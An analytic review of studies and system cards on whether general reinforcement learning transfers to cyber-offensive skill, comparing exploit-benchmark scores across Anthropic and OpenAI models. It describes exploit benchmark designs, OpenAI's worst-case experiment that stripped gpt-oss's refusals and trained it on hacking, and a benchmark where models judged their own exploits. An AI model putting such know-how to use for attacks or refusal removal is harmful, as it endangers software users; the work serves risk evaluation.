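Training a model on office work can improve its programming. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 tasks that involved documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing real software projects, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. After the training, the model reread less material, wrote shorter fixes, and ran formal tests in nearly twice as many attempts.

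Ritchie and colleagues think the model learned to keep track of its goals and check its own work. They present this as a hypothesis because they didn't compare training on the office tasks with an equal amount of training on shorter or simpler ones.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, then tested a much larger model, Kimi K2.7 Code, which has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion at a time. They trained it on 1,700 coding tasks, of which 1,000 were changes to existing software projects and 700 were command-line jobs. They scored each attempt by the fraction of hidden checks it passed, so passing 3 of 12 checks scored 0.25. In the software projects, an attempt scored zero if it broke any existing function that the tests covered.

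The model improved on all six outside benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before, % | After, % |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software projects) | 60.1 | 64.8 |
| DeepSWE (adding features) | 31.0 | 43.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 67.4 | 82.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 (harder command-line tasks) | 1.4 | 12.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 (a revision of version 3) | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| SWE-Marathon (building complete systems) | 5.0 | 25.0 |

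Some of these gains rest on very few tasks. On SWE-Marathon, the model went from completing one of 20 tasks to completing five. But the pooled improvement is statistically significant, and it holds for the benchmarks released after the researchers collected their training tasks.

Mehta and colleagues compared attempts before and after training and found that the original model had usually come close to a solution. Its median failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86% of the checks for the new feature. The trained model more often kept track of every requirement and tested its own assumptions. One SWE-Marathon task was to write a program that decompresses files, with no working tool to check it against. Although nothing in the training had involved compression, the trained model first wrote a compressor, used it to make test files, and checked that the decompressor recovered the originals.

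These habits should also help an agent carry out a long attack. Both studies come from Surge AI, which supplies training data and was testing its own tasks, so an independent replication would be valuable.

### Evidence from security tests

Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 3 both include security tasks alongside system administration, science and other tasks, so their overall scores don't show whether performance on the security tasks improved.

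No published study appears to compare a model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities before and after reinforcement learning on ordinary code alone. The closest result uses capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the solver must recover a hidden string.

*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 300 hacking challenges. A 32-billion-parameter model specialised in software engineering solved 12.7% of them, while a general model of the same size, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, solved 23.2%. At first sight, training on software repair seems to have made the model worse at hacking.

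However, this comparison has two serious problems. The software model was trained by imitation, the method that caused losses in Huan and colleagues' experiment. It also started from a different model, the coding version of Qwen2.5, so the gap may have existed before the software training.

Another possible explanation is that the smaller software model, with 7 billion parameters, struggled with unfamiliar tools or instructions. It solved none of the challenges, while its general counterpart solved 10.8%. After both had trained on security tasks, they scored 16.7% and 16.8%. The software model probably would not have caught up so completely if it had lost much of its underlying skill.

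### What seems to determine transfer

The training method clearly affects what a model loses, but it doesn't explain what the model gains. All 18 models in Hu and colleagues' survey were trained with reinforcement learning, yet their results outside their training domains ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24.

Shared structure explains more of the transfer between domains. Mathematics and code both require exact, step-by-step reasoning, and office work and software repair both require an agent to keep a long plan in order. But shared structure doesn't easily explain why training on knowledge-intensive questions improves mathematics. Hu and colleagues suggest that loosely structured problems contain the elements of structured ones, although their experiment doesn't test this. If shared structure is enough for transfer, it is also surprising that training on writing code helps only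 a little with predicting what code does.

The amount of relevant pretraining text can explain both results. A model pretrained on a lot of mathematics might improve at it after almost any reinforcement learning, while a model pretrained on few output-prediction exercises would need training on them. But Cheng, Hao and colleagues inferred which domains were familiar without measuring how often each appeared in the pretraining text. A better test would pretrain several models on different amounts of text about one subject, give them all the same training in another, and compare how much they improved at the first.

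For hacking, both explanations predict more transfer to finding vulnerabilities than to developing exploits. Debugging has more in common with finding vulnerabilities, and public text probably covers common flaws better than ways to defeat the newest defences. A model that finds flaws well but exploits them poorly therefore fits either explanation.

Some capture-the-flag challenges could help distinguish the explanations. Breaking a badly designed cipher, for example, has little in common with everyday programming, but competitors often publish detailed solutions. Zhuo and colleagues collected 6,188 capture-the-flag write-ups for their training data. General training should improve performance on well-documented puzzles of this kind if pretraining text matters most, but the improvement should be small if shared structure matters most.

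### Whether the results apply to frontier models

Most of these experiments briefly trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in a single domain. Transfer could be stronger in the most capable models, because they have learned more in pretraining that reinforcement learning can bring out. On AIME problems, Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning caught up with the trained version once both had 64 attempts. The 32-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning never caught up with its trained version, which suggests that the larger model gained something beyond reliability from the training.

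How hard a task is also depends on the model. Training in other domains did little to improve scores on the hardest tests, but a task that is nearly impossible for a model with 7 billion parameters may be only moderately hard for a frontier model. If transfer works best on moderately hard tasks, each generation of models should gain more skills from training in other domains, possibly including parts of exploit development.

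Developers train frontier models on many domains at once. In Cheng, Hao and colleagues' experiment, a copy of the model trained on all six domains matched or beat the copies trained on just one, although it was trained on six times as many examples. Studies that train on one domain at a time could miss benefits that come from combining several.

There are also reasons to expect less transfer. Hu and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the same family and found that larger models gained more in their training domain, but their gains in other domains didn't increase as much. The gap between the two kinds of gain also widened during training before levelling off. Training a very large model for a long time might therefore improve it mainly in its training domain. Small-model experiments can also exaggerate transfer when they start from a model that hasn't been trained to answer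 questions, because some of the improvement can come from learning to do so. Frontier models already follow instructions, so further training can't produce those gains again.

Most of the experiments also use Alibaba's Qwen models, which may respond unusually to training. Cheng, Hao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Qwen's reasoning improved after training with random rewards or a single example, while other model families improved much less. Qwen's gains across domains could therefore be larger than those of other models.

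Kimi K2.7 Code belongs to a different family and is far closer to frontier size. Its developer had already specialised it for programming, but training it on 1,700 more tasks still improved its performance on unfamiliar work, such as building complete systems over several hours. This suggests that large models can still benefit from general training, at least within software.

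## Frontier models trained without security tasks

Anthropic's 2026 releases are closer to the case that worries people, a frontier model gaining dangerous skills from general training, than the experiments described so far. The models were among the strongest at the time, and Anthropic directly tested how well they could find and exploit security flaws. There was no controlled comparison, so the evidence comes from comparing releases.

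### From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues compared Opus 4.6 with the newer Mythos Preview on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages. Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. In 29 more attempts, Mythos Preview gained control of a register. Controlling a register, which holds values the processor is working on, is a step towards running an attacker's own code.

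Carlini and colleagues also ran both models on about 7,000 entry points (places where a program takes in outside data) in open-source software. They graded the worst crash each model could cause, from tier 1 for a basic crash to tier 5 for complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest tiers and a single crash at tier 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest tiers, more than twice as many, and reached tier 5 on ten programs, which Opus 4.6 did not do on any.

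Two benchmarks from academic researchers show a similar jump. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. No other model run under the same conditions achieved it on any. Of the 898 flaws then in ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited 157 within two hours each, and Opus 4.6 exploited 15.

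One ExploitBench result also suggests that Mythos Preview did more than recall exploits from its training text. Public exploits for a 2023 flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, who co-wrote the benchmark, had privately discussed the approach the model used with the developer of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Lee says no information about the technique was public. The model therefore seems to have combined things it knew in a way nobody had published. In the experiments on combining skills, small models mostly failed to do this unless they had practised combinations. A single case can't show whether Mythos Preview had practised anything similar.

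Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general improvements, but they don't separate the effects of these improvements from those of other differences between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. If Mythos Preview is much larger, for example, some of the new skill could come from having learned more in pretraining. The skill would still be a by-product, but reinforcement learning on code would explain less of it.

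### The policy for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5

Opus is Anthropic's line of models for general release. The Mythos models are stronger at security work, and only vetted partners can use them with the security safeguards relaxed. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in May 2026, Mythos 5 in June and Opus 5 in July.

In its announcement of Opus 5, Anthropic said it had intentionally avoided training the model on cyber tasks. In the system card published at the same time, it said only that it "did not deliberately train" Opus 5 on them. This weaker claim could be true even if nobody had looked for such tasks and kept them out. Neither statement defines a cyber task.

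The policy is less visible in the documents for the other two models. In May, Anthropic described Opus 4.8's training data only in general terms, and mentioned no such policy there or in its account of the model's security tests. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) described the training data in almost the same way and did not say whether it included security tasks.

Opus 4.8's results were what one might expect of a model that had learned to debug software but not to attack it. Anthropic reports that it succeeded on 78.8% of tasks in CyberGym, which gives the model a description of a known flaw and asks it to trigger the flaw. This was close to Mythos Preview's 83.1%. On the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 produced a full exploit in 8.8% of attempts, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview.

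Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 on most of these tests. Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on CyberGym, and its rate of full Firefox exploits was 1.2%. But in a test of finding and exploiting flaws without hints, Opus 4.7 reached the second-highest grade on three targets, while Opus 4.8 never got above the middle grade.

### How the tests work

Anthropic ran five security tests on Opus 5, all with the usual safeguards off. The tests cover different parts of an attack and differ in how much help the model gets.

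ExploitBench tests exploit development on 41 flaws in V8. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. It can earn up to 16 "capability flags", which range from reaching the faulty code and causing a crash to arbitrary code execution. V8's normal defences stay on. The scoring program reruns each exploit with a different memory layout to catch any that have a leaked memory address written into them. Anthropic made ten attempts per flaw, or 410 in total. In half of them, the test program prompted the model to continue if it stopped early without a complete exploit.

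Anthropic developed OSS-Fuzz to test both finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. Its name and software come from a Google project that looks for flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. Anthropic used about 830 entry points from 228 open-source projects. At each one, the model must find a flaw in a fully patched version of the program, without clues, and then gain as much control of the program as it can. A crash caused by a memory error scores 0.2, and writing outside the permitted memory scores 0.4. Higher scores require increasingly precise control, up to 1.0 for making the program jump to instructions of the attacker's choice.

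The Firefox 147 test starts from 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 found. The model has to pick one that looks useful and turn it into an exploit that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. Anthropic ran five attempts per category. The target is Firefox's JavaScript engine run on its own, without the browser's process sandbox, which keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. An exploit that earns a full score would therefore not be enough to attack an ordinary user's browser.

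CyScenarioBench, from the AI security testing company Irregular, measures whether a model can carry out an attack with many stages that depend on one another. The simulated networks include monitoring that responds to intruders, and employees, some more careful than others. Irregular bases the scenarios on real incidents but builds each one from scratch and keeps them private, so a model can't have read the solutions. Anthropic used nine of the scenarios.

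ExploitGym has the broadest set of targets. The version Anthropic used contains 869 known flaws in ordinary applications, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The model receives the source code and an input that triggers the flaw, and must exploit the flaw to reach a secret it has no permission to read. Anthropic shows the results as a chart and describes Opus 5 as much better than Opus 4.8, and as approaching Mythos 5 when each attempt lasts two hours. It makes no such claim about the six-hour attempts in the same chart.

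In ExploitGym, reaching the secret counts only if a judge decides that the exploit used the intended flaw. In Anthropic's runs, each model judged its own exploits, so a model that judged leniently would have raised its own score.

The table gives the results of the other four tests. The last column shows how far Opus 5 had moved from Opus 4.8's score towards Mythos 5's:

share of gap closed = (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) / (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8)

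For full Firefox exploits, this is (131 − 22) / (221 − 22), or 109/199, which is about 55%.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| ExploitBench, average flags out of 16 (with urging) | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
| Firefox 147, at least register control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
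| ExploitBench, complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox 147, full exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench, average solve rate | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

### What the spread suggests

Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws and at the early steps of exploiting them, but did less well at completing exploits and at long operations against defended networks. This roughly fits the prediction that general training helps most with work that resembles debugging.

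In the Firefox tests, Opus 4.8 reached at least register control in 172 attempts and completed the exploit in 22 of them (13%). Opus 5 completed 131 of 218 such attempts (60%), and Mythos 5 completed 221 of 225 (98%). All three models could usually start an exploit, so they differed mostly in how often they finished it. Mowshowitz similarly says that Opus 5 can't string together many exploits on the fly as Mythos 5 can.

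Even so, Opus 5 improved greatly at that last stage, from 2 complete exploits to 99 on ExploitBench with V8's defences switched on. If Anthropic's account of the training is right, general training alone can make a model a capable exploit developer. The overlap between debugging and hacking clearly predicts only that general training would improve vulnerability discovery.

The CyScenarioBench result fits less well with the idea that skill carries over mainly through persistence. If a model had only become better at staying on course, it should have gained most on long operations. Opus 5 gained only 9 percentage points on CyScenarioBench's long operations, compared with 44 on full Firefox exploits. But the result rests on only nine challenges, and the monitoring can still catch a model that stays on course.

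Several features of the tests make the exact percentages less reliable than they look. On OSS-Fuzz, Mythos Preview had some success on 76.7% of targets, Opus 5 on 79.4% and Mythos 5 on 80.0%. Scores this close may mean the models had reached the limit of what the test can measure, in which case harder targets could reveal a difference in their ability to find flaws.

Anthropic has also published two conflicting success rates for Opus 4.8 on this measure. According to the system cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the model succeeded on 38.5% of targets and failed on 61.5%, but the Mythos 5 card lists 61.5% as the success rate. If the Mythos 5 figure is correct, Opus 5 closed 97% of an 18.5-percentage-point gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, instead of 99% of a 41.5-point gap. Opus 5 is almost level with Mythos 5 either way, but its improvement over Opus 4.8 would be less than half as large.

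The 31% doesn't mean much because it is based on only 17 complete OSS-Fuzz exploits. If each exploit was equally likely to come from Opus 5 or Mythos 5, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 13 would happen about one time in twenty. The gap on Firefox, with 131 exploits against 221, is far too large to be due to chance.

These shares also depend on the scale used to measure progress. An increase from 1% to 10% is only nine percentage points, but it multiplies the odds of success by eleven. Measuring progress in log-odds raises Opus 5's share of the gap on complete ExploitBench exploits from 75% to 91%. Its share barely changes on Firefox, at 56%, and rises to 45% on CyScenarioBench. Opus 5 therefore clearly lags in completing exploits on Firefox, but its lag on ExploitBench is much less clear.

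The Firefox test shows that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at recognising a promising crash and using it to gain some control. Anthropic cites the test as further evidence that Opus 5 is nearly as good at finding vulnerabilities, but it can't support that claim because it supplies the crashes. Among the tests in the table, only OSS-Fuzz measures whether a model can find a flaw with no clues.

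### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute tested early versions of Opus 5 on three of its cyber ranges, allowing 100 million tokens per attempt. In the institute's findings, which Anthropic reproduces in full, Opus 5 is closer to the Mythos models than it is on CyScenarioBench.

The institute's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with weak security. Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts. According to Anthropic, the institute had earlier reported 6 of 10 for Mythos 5. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be chance, but Opus 5 clearly wasn't far behind Mythos 5.

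"Doing Life" adds some basic defences to a similar network, including anti-virus software on every machine and signed network traffic that an intruder can't alter. No model has completed it. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, but it was less consistent in the later stages and completed fewer steps on average than either Mythos model. The average is probably the better comparison, because a single best attempt can be lucky.

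The third range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview is the only model to have completed it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 5 captured three of the five flags in its best attempts. Anthropic says that when Mythos 5 was released, it was the strongest model the company had evaluated at security work, but Opus 5 completed more steps on average on this range, so rankings appear to depend a good deal on the target.

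The institute concludes that Opus 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it has a foothold inside, and that the Mythos models are about equally capable. The institute's test ranges record suspicious activity, but nobody acts on it, and the model doesn't have to choose a target or find its own way in. CyScenarioBench includes monitoring that reacts, which may be why Opus 5 fell further behind there. The institute gives no score for Opus 4.8 on the two company networks, so its results don't show how much of the gap Opus 5 closed on them.

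An outside tester produced these figures, which makes it harder to dismiss Opus 5's skill as a product of how Anthropic ran its own tests. The figures don't show how the model acquired that skill.

### Other explanations

Mythos 5 is a poor stand-in for "Opus 5 with security training". The two models differ in other, undisclosed ways, and there is no public statement that Mythos 5 had security training. If it had none, its lead over Opus 5 reflects only those other differences, and the remaining 45% of the Firefox gap is not a result of leaving security tasks out of Opus 5's training.

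Two models without targeted training can differ in how well they exploit flaws in one browser while scoring about the same on another. By Anthropic's account, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 5 had explicit training in hacking. Mythos Preview produced full exploits in 70.8% of Firefox attempts and Opus 5 in 52.4%, a difference about half the size of the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which covers a different browser, Opus 5 scored slightly higher, with an average of 10.14 flags compared with 9.90 for Mythos Preview.

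Some evidence suggests that exploit skill does not simply follow programming skill. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score on CursorBench, a test of programming. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so Opus 5 was about as good as Mythos 5 at this kind of programming. Yet Mythos 5 far outscored it on Firefox exploits. Security training would explain the gap, and so would a larger model's greater knowledge of unusual details, such as how a browser engine arranges its memory.

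The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 has fewer confounding factors, because Anthropic says it applied the same policy to both. But Opus 5 could have picked up security skills in ways the policy didn't cover, such as from training text written by other models. Mythos Preview already existed when Anthropic was finishing Opus 5. If Mythos Preview wrote some of that text, Opus 5 could have learned useful habits from it, even from answers to ordinary programming questions.

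Anthropic hasn't said which models generated Opus 5's synthetic training data. The system cards for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 also list synthetic data, so its presence alone doesn't explain why Opus 5 improved. If Mythos Preview generated the data, and did learn to hack without targeted training, Opus 5's skill would still be an indirect by-product of general training. Another developer that left out security tasks but had no such model to generate data might see a smaller improvement.

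Newer public text could also have helped Opus 5, whose knowledge runs to May 2026. By then Mozilla had fixed the Firefox flaws and the V8 flaws in ExploitBench were public, so the training data could have included the fixes or discussions of them. Newer text should matter less for OSS-Fuzz, which uses fully patched programs, and not at all for the private CyScenarioBench challenges. Opus 5 improved on both, so familiarity with the answers can't fully explain its gains.

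It is unclear whether ordinary bug-fixing tasks count as cyber training. In its rules for customers, Anthropic treats looking for vulnerabilities in source code as a core part of secure software development and lets anyone use Opus 5 for it. The company blocks the same search in compiled programs because attackers are more likely to need it. If Anthropic drew a similar line when choosing training tasks, practice at finding flaws in source code might not have counted as a cyber task. There is no public evidence that it did, but finding flaws in source code is the one skill on which Opus 5 caught up almost completely.

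Such practice would explain less of the improvement in exploit development, because it doesn't reward a model for defeating V8's defences. To explain 99 complete exploits, the training data would have to contain either a fair number of real exploit tasks that nobody had noticed, or text that taught the missing steps. General improvement seems at least as likely an explanation. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as much stronger at checking its work and trying again until it succeeds. In one engineering task, it had to rebuild a machine part from a drawing it couldn't view, so it wrote image-analysis software to recover the shape from the pixels. Exploit development often requires similar indirect measurement, because the attacker can't see the target's memory.

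Opus 4.8 may also have been unusually weak at hacking. Anthropic had tried to reduce the hacking ability of its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and the effect could have lasted into Opus 4.8. Some of Opus 5's improvement would then be recovered skill rather than new skill. This probably isn't the main explanation, since Opus 4.6 came before that attempt and almost never produced a working Firefox exploit either.

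Most of the pattern would also hold if Opus 4.8's score were higher. Suppose it would have produced 60 full Firefox exploits instead of 22 if nothing had held it back. Opus 5 would then have closed 44% of the gap to Mythos 5 instead of 55%, and would still have produced more than twice as many exploits as Opus 4.8.

All of this depends on Anthropic's own account of its training, which no outside auditor appears to have checked. An auditor could search the training environments for capture-the-flag challenges, memory errors and scoring programs that reward a crash, and count how often the model practised on each. Anthropic also has a reason to prefer this account, because a developer looks better if a dangerous skill emerged unintentionally than if the developer set out to build it.

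Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its security tests and substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of them, including ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. When it described how it trained Mythos 5.1, the company again didn't say whether the data included security tasks. These results therefore can't show whether Mythos's lead over Opus comes from security training or from other differences between the two lines.

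## What training on security tasks adds

Academic groups and OpenAI have trained models on security tasks and tested them before and after, which measures the effect of targeted training more directly than Anthropic's releases allow. Most of these models were far weaker than Opus 5, and most of the training tasks were capture-the-flag challenges.

### Scoring a security task

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the scoring program only has to compare the model's answer with a hidden string, called the flag. Checking a claimed crash is nearly as simple. Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025), in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, wrote software that generates capture-the-flag challenges. It picks one of 50 kinds of weak or misused encryption, encrypts a random flag, and adds a short story. Because each flag is new, a model can't have memorised it, and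 the supply of puzzles is practically unlimited.

Realistic targets are harder to find. Many competitions offer only temporary access to their vulnerable programs, and Zhuo and colleagues consider the resulting lack of training data the main reason open models lagged in security.

An automatic score also doesn't help with tasks the model almost never solves. When Muzsai and colleagues tried harder puzzles, the model rarely found a flag and instead earned smaller rewards for things like correct formatting. They ended up training only on easy puzzles.

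### Small models and capture-the-flag challenges

In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo and colleagues simulated targets because working ones were scarce. One language model acted as the contestant, and a second simulated the contestant's computer by generating the output of each command. The second model had access to a solution published by a human contestant and gave hints when the first got stuck. DeepSeek-V3-0324, a large general model, filled both roles. The researchers kept 9,464 attempts that recovered the right flag and trained smaller open models to imitate them. This was supervised training rather than RLVR, and the simulated attacks did not run against real programs.

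They then gave each model one attempt at 323 real challenges. The table shows the percentage solved by two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models.

| Parameters | Qwen2.5 before | Qwen2.5 after | Qwen3 before | Qwen3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion (Qwen2.5) or 8 billion (Qwen3) | 10.8 | 16.8 | 13.3 | 23.2 |
| 14 billion | 14.9 | 25.7 | 20.1 | 29.1 |
| 32 billion | 23.2 | 27.9 | 22.0 | 33.4 |

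At every size, the older model with a modest amount of security training beat the newer model without it by 3.5 to 5.9 percentage points. Without security training, the newer generation improved on the older one by at most 5.2 points, and by nothing at 32 billion parameters.

Most of the improvement was on easier challenges. The largest Qwen3 model went from solving 71 challenges to solving 108. Of the 37 additional challenges, 15 were at high-school level and 17 at university level. The model still solved only 7 of the 40 professional challenges, up from 2.

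After training, this model performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3-0324, the model that had produced its training examples. The training therefore brought a small model up to the level of much larger general models, but this result doesn't show that security training can take a model beyond general models of the same period.

Zhuo, Wang and colleagues used real programs in a second project, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025). They set up 658 challenges from an archive that Arizona State University maintains for teaching, each in its own isolated container. Two larger models, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3-0324, solved 274 of them, sometimes with hints from published solutions. The smaller Qwen3 models learned from 486 of the successful attempts.

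The 32-billion-parameter model then solved 31.9% of the same three sets of test challenges, 9.9 points above its starting score of 22.0% in *Cyber-Zero*. Training in *Cyber-Zero* on about twenty times as many examples had added 11.4 points. Attempts against real programs may be better teaching material, but the small difference between the two gains also suggests that much of the improvement comes from things a model can learn quickly, such as how to work with a terminal. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo and colleagues noticed that their trained models read messy output better and got stuck less often.

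The study by Muzsai and colleagues supports the same conclusion, and it did use reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with GRPO for about 250 steps on their encryption puzzles. At first the model often wrote a suitable program and then made up an answer instead of running it. Within 50 steps, the share of answers in the correct format rose from about 40% to nearly 80%. The share of attempts that found the flag rose more slowly, from 10% to 30% over the whole run.

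After training, the model solved 88% of test puzzles in at least one of eight attempts. Its score before training is 10% in the paper's tables but 35% in the introduction. The 88% is for easy puzzles, while the 10% appears to come from a set that covers all difficulty levels, so the two may not be comparable. The same problem affects comparisons with other models. Llama 4 Scout, a newer and larger model, solved 12% of the mixed set, and OpenAI's o3 solved 92%. The small model probably overtook Llama 4 Scout on this kind of puzzle, but it's less clear how close it came to o3.

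The skill transferred only a little to picoCTF, a set of 120 ordinary security challenges. Two versions of the training, both with hints, raised the score by 11 points to 18%, while the version without hints raised it by one point. Most of the challenges came with files that the agent couldn't handle well, which limited how much any version could raise the score.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI ran a much stronger test in August 2025, while deciding whether to release the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Once the weights were public, anyone could retrain the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore tried to make it as dangerous as a skilled attacker could with millions of dollars' worth of computing. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods, first to remove the model's refusals and then to train it for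 hacking and for biology.

Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag hacking challenges, giving it a terminal and a web browser. It then did slightly better on professional challenges it hadn't seen, but the gain was within the margin of error. It still scored below o3, a general model that OpenAI had already released. On five cyber ranges, o3 and all versions of gpt-oss failed every time unless they received hints. Wallace and colleagues also trained gpt-oss to imitate a stronger internal model, and separately let it choose among several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

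One reason for the small gain is that the original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals made no difference. Browsing rarely helped either. Most of the failures came from errors that had little to do with security, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools, ignoring hints, and giving up on promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as a general agent, so Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that a little security training didn't fix the problems that remained.

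This fits the academic results. The small Qwen and Llama models had weak agent skills, and security practice supplied some of what they lacked. The software-engineering models in *Cyber-Zero*, which had done unusually badly at first, gained the most, with the larger one rising from 12.7% to 26.3%. Model size by itself explains less, since the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained slightly more than the 8-billion-parameter one. The gains seem to depend on how much general agent training a model has already had, though the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

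The OpenAI experiment may also have missed some improvement. It counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, while Zhuo and colleagues allowed only one attempt. Reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable at things they can already do sometimes, and a score based on 12 attempts misses part of that gain. The training set was also small and skewed towards encryption puzzles. Wallace and colleagues note that it contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, so it offered little practice at the kind of work that Mythos Preview became known for.

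Scores rose much more in biology, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of those gains to removing refusals and to web browsing. On one set of open-ended questions about biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the approximate score of human experts. The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built training data for that weakness. It beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own tests, by a single point.

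The researchers also looked at whether gpt-oss's pretraining data had limited its abilities, since OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology-related data. After removing both models' refusals, they found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained on the full amount. Halving some of the data evidently made little difference, but removing all of it would be a much stronger test.

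### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI later brought this kind of training into its products. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), the February launch announcement, calls the coding model "the first we've directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the technical report published the same day, doesn't repeat the claim. Neither document describes the training tasks or gives their number, and the claim covers only finding vulnerabilities, not developing exploits.

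GPT-5.2-Codex, the model that GPT-5.3-Codex replaced, was already good at security work. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), published when the model was released in December 2025, described the model's security abilities as significantly stronger than before. If GPT-5.3-Codex really was the first model trained directly on security tasks, that earlier improvement came without such training.

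The table compares the two models' scores in per cent. The first four tests cover general computer work and the rest cover security.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software projects) | 56.4 | 56.8 |
| SWE-Lancer IC Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 76.0 | 81.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 64.0 | 77.3 |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a desktop computer) | 38.2 | 64.7 |
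| Capture-the-flag challenges | 67.4 | 77.6 |
| CVE-Bench (attacking web applications) | 87 | 90 |
| OpenAI's cyber ranges, scenarios solved | 53 | 80 |
| Irregular, simulated network attacks | 68 | 86 |
| Irregular, vulnerability research and exploitation | 75 | 72 |
| Irregular, evading detection | 52 | 53 |

GPT-5.3-Codex made its big security gains on cyber ranges and simulated network attacks, where a model has to stay on track through a long operation. It also improved greatly at command-line work and at using a desktop computer, which require the same persistence. Its score rose about 10 points on capture-the-flag challenges, compared with 13 on Terminal-Bench. Training to find vulnerabilities should help most on tests of that skill, but the model's score fell slightly on Irregular's vulnerability tests and rose only three points on CVE-Bench. On these figures, most of the security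 improvement could have come from general training.

However, none of the tests cleanly measures what OpenAI trained the model to do. Finding a vulnerability often means reading source code, but in CVE-Bench the model must probe a web application from outside. GPT-5.2-Codex had also scored so high on CVE-Bench that there was little room for improvement. Irregular ran the two models with different agent software, so a three-point drop means little. A test like the one Anthropic built on Google's OSS-Fuzz project, in which the model searches patched programs for new flaws, would have been much more informative.

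The capture-the-flag results are also hard to interpret. OpenAI announced the 10-point gain without explaining how it ran the test. In the system card, it reports no material change on professional challenges when a model has 12 attempts at each. If the announcement counted single attempts, both results could come from a model that had become more reliable without solving any new challenges. OpenAI hasn't said whether that's the explanation.

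The cyber-range results are the best hint of a new skill. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex solved 8, but an older model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had solved 9. Only three of the 12 were beyond all the earlier models in OpenAI's comparison. In one, the model had to notice that a server was running an altered program, find a copy of it, work out how it functioned without source code, and break in. Earlier models had managed this only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed. In another, GPT-5.3-Codex found a flaw in a network service by experimenting with it. The third required patience more than new skill, because the model had to keep control of a machine over an unreliable connection.

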